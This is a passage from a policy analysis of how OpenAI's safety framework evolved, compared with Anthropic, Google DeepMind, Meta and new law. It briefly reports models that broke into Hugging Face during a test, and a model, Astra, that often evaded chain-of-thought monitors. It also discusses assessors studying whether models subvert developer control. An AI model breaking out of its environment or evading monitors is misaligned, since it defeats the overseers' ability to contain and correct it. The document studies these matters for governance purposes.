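OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, so the first review was due by 15 April 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have announced one by then. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May 2026, OpenAI wrote that it would continue to "use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but it did not publish a new version.

ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policy pages, detected a reorganization of OpenAI's safety page on 19 August. The page had previously featured the April 2025 framework among its main resources. The new version gave more prominence to recent documents, including one from the day before in which OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework.

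OpenAI had therefore clearly reconsidered the framework by August 2026, 16 months after the revision. It may also have privately reviewed the framework on time. If so, it left the safeguards standard for Critical models unwritten less than five months before OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

### The embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, as its competitor Anthropic had already done in a similar pledge. Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

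OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Most of the details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

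| Assessor | What it will study | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a later study of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
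| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment; a public report |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publications |

The publication terms are better than those in the 2025 contract excerpts. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control over its report and will disclose what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

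The terms still leave important gaps in what Apollo and Transluce can publish. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The models that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased one, so if Transluce found signs of similar behavior in such a model, it might be unable to warn the public.

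Transluce could still warn the board, because the Safety and Security Committee will receive its complete, unredacted findings. This gives the board a regular source of information that does not depend on OpenAI's managers, at least for this pilot. The monthly reports under the framework's 2023 version came from OpenAI's own staff.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards yet existed for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees the company had not approved in advance.

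Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" access, so OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, but he welcomed the choice of assessors and found their investigations valuable. He had some doubts about Goodfire, whose work looked a lot like ordinary contract work for OpenAI.

Even with full access, this program would not replace the audits of 2023, because the assessors will concentrate on alignment and monitoring, and no one is assigned to check OpenAI's capability ratings for biology or cybersecurity. The program does bring back some outside scrutiny of models during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of the final model could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. This is a good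 argument against testing mainly the final model. But the incident happened during a test, so more tests alone would not have prevented it. OpenAI also needed better isolation and monitoring.

### How much the pace of releases explains

OpenAI justified automated testing on the grounds that reasoning models allowed faster releases. After such a technical change, even a company without competitors would want tests it could repeat quickly.

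Competition explains why human testers had so little time better than the technical change does. OpenAI could have used automated tests for minor updates and still given testers several weeks with each major model. City AM linked the shorter tests to the race with Google, Meta and xAI, and competition had already led Altman to promise earlier releases.

OpenAI probably narrowed its duty to fine-tune for the same mixture of reasons. It had a principled argument about what attackers' access would let them do, but the change also spared it one of its slowest tests just as it was speeding up. If that argument had been the whole reason, OpenAI could easily have explained it in the change log.

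A faster pace of releases doesn't explain well why OpenAI ended the audits and monthly reports. Neither had to delay a release, since the advisory group set the timing of the audits, and a board that oversees more releases arguably needs more information. OpenAI may have found the reports repetitive or had trouble finding suitable auditors. Either would support the explanation that it rethought its approach internally, but the company gave no reason for these changes.

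Officials had become less likely to ask for the audits, which may have made it easier for OpenAI to drop them. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) described continuing work with government testers at the British institute and at CAISI, the renamed American one.

Competition pushed OpenAI toward more outside scrutiny in this case, since Altman made his stronger promise in response to Anthropic's pledge, before the White House accord on AI. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented the embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the accord, which would suggest that government pressure led it to accept more scrutiny.

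## What other AI developers and lawmakers did over the same period

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta can help separate the three explanations. All four dealt with the same US government and competed for many of the same customers, so a change that only OpenAI made is more likely to have had a cause inside the company.

### What Anthropic had changed by October 2024

Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. The company rewrote it on 15 October 2024, three weeks before the US election and three months before DeepSeek released R1. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) already contained versions of five changes that OpenAI made the following April:

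- Competitors. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.
- Persuasion. Anthropic recognized the risks of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them, because it considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood".
- Replication. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy and sustain itself would have triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation.
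- Reports. Anthropic introduced a Capability Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on its protections.
- Testing intervals. Anthropic doubled, from three months to six, how long it could go on improving a model through fine-tuning and similar methods before considering a full round of tests.

President Biden's executive order was still in force when Anthropic made its changes, so government retreat is a poor explanation for them. Trump's return to office and the release of DeepSeek's R1 can't explain where the ideas came from, but they might help explain why OpenAI adopted them when it did.

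Anthropic cited experience for two of the changes. It no longer thought that replication at its chosen level called for stricter safeguards, and it had found that testing every three months made its teams test less thoroughly. OpenAI could easily have learned the same lessons. But Anthropic kept a fixed schedule, with a check after six months of improvements or a fourfold rise in effective compute, whichever came first, while OpenAI dropped its compute rule without setting a schedule. A calendar-based rule can catch reasoning models that improve without much extra training.

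### What OpenAI acknowledged borrowing

In its footnotes, OpenAI credited Anthropic for the paired reports and Meta for part of the criteria for Tracked Categories. The reports are the clearest case of a change that came from neither politics nor the events of early 2025, since Anthropic had introduced them six months earlier and they add work for the company that writes them.

The criteria that OpenAI used to exclude persuasion came partly from a framework that Meta had promised governments it would publish. Meta published it two weeks into the Trump administration, but Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) pointed out that Meta had committed at the 2024 Seoul summit to identifying thresholds for "intolerable risk".

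OpenAI's marginal-risk clause closely resembles Anthropic's footnote, though OpenAI did not credit anyone for it. OpenAI's clause is stricter because it requires the company to confirm the facts rigorously and to stay more protective than the competitor.

Anthropic had promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate the danger. OpenAI's clause includes no such promise, which is consistent with the company's recent request for a purely voluntary partnership with the government. The omission is slight evidence that the government's retreat from regulation influenced the revision, though the rest of the clause points to rivalry between developers.

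### How the companies' rules treat careless competitors

The table gives the main provisions on competitors in the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in order of date.

| Date | Developer | What the rule allows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Lowering required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to regulate |
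| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Making its own adoption of the protocols depend on whether others adopt similar ones | None stated |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Lowering required safeguards after a competitor's high-risk release | Confirm it; announce it; do not meaningfully raise overall risk; stay more protective |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Counting competitors' weaker safeguards in favor of its own release | Internal review of the safety case |
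| February 2026 | Anthropic | Falling short of its own recommendations for the industry | Explain publicly any reliance on marginal risk |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had no such provision when it first appeared in May 2024. Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) came out on 4 February 2025, only 15 days after Trump's inauguration and the release of R1, which is probably less time than a large company would need to write and approve it. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", since one company's protection of its model weights achieves little if others leave similar models exposed.

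In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed the sentence about its adoption depending on others. However, version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lets reviewers treat the added risk of a release as low if another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected. This resembles the less prominent provision in Section 4.2 of OpenAI's framework.

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and added an appendix on competitors. The current text, version 3.4 (2026), explains the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful one paused while others continued. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for, and that it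 could not commit to its recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic gave the rivalry explanation in its own words, but it is a different company and did so ten months after OpenAI's revision. Its statement makes it more plausible that OpenAI had similar worries in 2025, and shows that a company could state them openly.

Anthropic sets two requirements for relying on marginal risk that Section 4.2 of OpenAI's framework does not. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company, must both approve the risk report. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk because the industry-wide danger is high, the report must compare the company's safeguards with competitors' and describe how the comparison affected the decision.

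The appendix can also make Anthropic stricter. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, it must delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards, it must match or exceed those safeguards. OpenAI's clause can only relax OpenAI's requirements, so a competitor's stronger safeguards never oblige it to do more.

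### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

When OpenAI removed its persuasion threshold in April 2025, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had one. Google DeepMind added one five months later in version 3.0 of its framework, dated 22 September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported the new category the same day. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

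Google DeepMind labeled the threshold "exploratory" and warned that it might change substantially. It didn't specify which situations count as high-stakes, so the wording is about as hard to test as OpenAI's old "country-wide change agent". Still, if a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind must prepare a safety case and have it reviewed before releasing the model to the public. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires no such step for persuasion.

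Google DeepMind and OpenAI started from similar premises about manipulation but made different decisions. Google DeepMind wrote that harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, which is close to OpenAI's argument that persuasion needs solutions at a societal level. Google DeepMind concluded that it did not need very expensive security for the weights of a model capable of manipulation, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework altogether.

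Google DeepMind has also worked on the measurement problem, describing a three-phase experiment with human participants (Google DeepMind, 2026). Researchers first record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to a model that steers them explicitly or less explicitly. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and observe behavior. The aim is to measure how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it. This experiment is far closer to the real danger than OpenAI's games in which one model tricked another.

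European law probably helps explain why Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. In July 2025 the EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offense, CBRN threats and loss of control. Google signed the Code. Two months later, version 3.0 of its framework included the new category and used language typical of the Code, such as "systemic risk" and a duty to act if the company's assurances are "materially undermined".

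Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement credited work with experts and lessons from earlier versions rather than the Code, so the Code's influence is an inference. The other companies' documents fit this inference reasonably well. Meta refused to sign the Code, and its later policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, focuses on chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Anthropic signed, but it handles legal requirements beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents, and that policy still has no threshold for persuasion.

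Google DeepMind may have added the threshold because another government required it, which would mean that official pressure does affect which risks these companies track. This complicates the comparison with OpenAI, which in April 2025 faced the American pressure while the European code was still unfinished.

### Where OpenAI was stricter or looser than its competitors

All three companies that had set a threshold for replication dropped it. Anthropic did so in October 2024, Google DeepMind in February 2025 and OpenAI in April. Google DeepMind explained that its new section on misalignment covered most of the danger, and that misuse of such a model would not require stronger safeguards at release. All three kept or added thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. These closely matching decisions, the first of which came before the change of president, are good evidence that people in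 the field had rethought the category.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI disagreed about nuclear and radiological risks. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold only for biology, which the company expanded in February 2025 to all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Two months later, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to its Research Categories. Google DeepMind evidently did not think that classified information made a threshold impossible, but its threshold covers all four kinds of weapon together, so it is not evidence that the company can measure nuclear risk well.

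Other developers only partly matched OpenAI's narrower rule on fine-tuning. In 2024 Anthropic told its testers to assume that someone might steal the weights, and to consider the fine-tuning a realistic attacker could do. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework counted any "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning, while later versions refer more generally to "scaffolding and other augmentations". Anthropic also promised a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, and still promised this in July 2026. A company in the same market could therefore keep an outside check, which makes competition a weaker explanation for OpenAI's decision to drop its audits.

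OpenAI ended up with a firmer rule on halting development than Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it "would" put work on hold or take other measures if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2025 it wrote that its response "may involve" a hold, and the response plans in its September version no longer mentioned one. Anthropic promised in 2024 to pause training if its security was inadequate, but its 2026 policy requires a delay only in the situations described in its appendix. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing. If rivalry were the only influence on OpenAI, it would probably have weakened its rule for Critical models too.

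Anthropic also made smaller changes around the time of OpenAI's revision. On 31 March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programs, but dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. Like OpenAI, it therefore left future standards unwritten. On 14 May it excluded theft by more kinds of insider from what its security had to prevent, arguing that theft by a few employees would not much affect the risk.

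*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. It also found that the gap between typical and best practice was largest in risk governance, where the median score was 20% and the group's best practices would earn 75%. It recommends using change logs that give reasons to judge such changes. By that standard, OpenAI did better than Google DeepMind, whose version 3.0 lists only the dates of earlier versions, but worse than Anthropic, which usually explained what it had removed. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* noted that Google DeepMind's next revision, version 3.1 of April 2026, was the only one without a press release.

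That revision mostly tightened the framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) kept the manipulation threshold, raised the recommended security for models that reach it, and added lower thresholds for CBRN threats and for models able to evade basic oversight. The oversight threshold had been "illustrative only" in September. Google DeepMind now requires periodic assessments of the danger once a model reaches it, whereas OpenAI still has no fixed threshold for undermining safeguards.

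### What European and Californian law added

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish reports on new models, and report critical safety incidents to the state. OpenAI had asked in March 2025 for federal protection from such state laws but had not obtained it.

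The EU Code's provisions are similar but more detailed. METR (2025) turned the Code's safety chapter into a sample policy for an imaginary developer, which shows how closely the Code follows the frameworks that companies had been writing voluntarily. The Code also makes outside evaluation the norm for the riskiest models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

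On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both sets of rules. The table compares it with the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
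| Manipulation | Left to other policies | Included, without a worked-out threshold |
| Serious incidents | No set procedure for telling authorities | Reports to authorities within legal deadlines |
| Reports on released models | Published for major releases | For the most capable models, a decision every six months on whether to update the report |
| Changes to the document | No deadline for publishing reasons | Reasons for material changes published within 30 days |
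| Yearly review | Required | Required, with a plan to correct any breach of the EU Code |
| Outside evaluators | If warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" use them |

The duties to report incidents and explain changes are more significant than the lower figures for harm, because OpenAI can no longer decide for itself whether outsiders hear about either. The financial threshold fell by a factor of more than a hundred, but OpenAI copied its upper two tiers for cybersecurity and biology almost word for word from the High and Critical thresholds, so a model does not reach a dangerous tier any sooner.

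OpenAI's document lists manipulation under "risk tiers" but describes no tiers for it. OpenAI wrote that its approach was still exploratory and that monitoring after release might work better than testing before it. The document also names nuclear and radiological risks, but its two upper CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. The law therefore brought these risks back into an OpenAI policy without producing usable thresholds for them. This weakens the argument that OpenAI could easily have written such thresholds in 2025, though Google DeepMind's attempt shows that it could have tried.

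Loss of control got three tiers, most of them labeled exploratory. A model reaches the second tier if it can do the work of a human expert on long tasks and reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. Astra showed only part of this ability in OpenAI's later tests. It often evaded such monitors but rarely evaded one that also checked its actions.

The new document also shows how little a written safeguard can guarantee. In it, OpenAI listed as a security measure that models run in isolated environments with restricted internet access "by default". Less than two months later, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face incident, which began in such an environment.

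### The accusation that OpenAI broke California law

California's law gives a company's published promises legal weight, so the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, and not only its own policy, over GPT-5.3-Codex's misalignment safeguards. OpenAI denied that the safeguards were required for that model, and the accusation was not a ruling by a court or regulator.

A similar accusation could be harder to bring now that OpenAI designates a later document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under California law. That document omits the disputed requirement for "large-scale internal deployment". If OpenAI broke only the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had broken a voluntary policy that goes beyond the law. Anthropic separates its voluntary policy from its legal documents in the same way. Both companies can still promise more than the law requires,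 with less legal risk if they fail to deliver.

### The White House accord

The federal government also began to ask more of AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a voluntary agreement with them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his administration's term for AI. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

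OpenAI removed outside audits from its framework in 2025. The accord restores the idea and adds a deadline, which the old version lacked. Its promise of an internal safety team is also notable after the dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July. How much the accord restores will depend on what the auditors are asked to do. Under the 2023 version, they were supposed to check OpenAI's capability scores and mitigations. If they audit only internal controls, they could find every procedure in order without repeating any tests.
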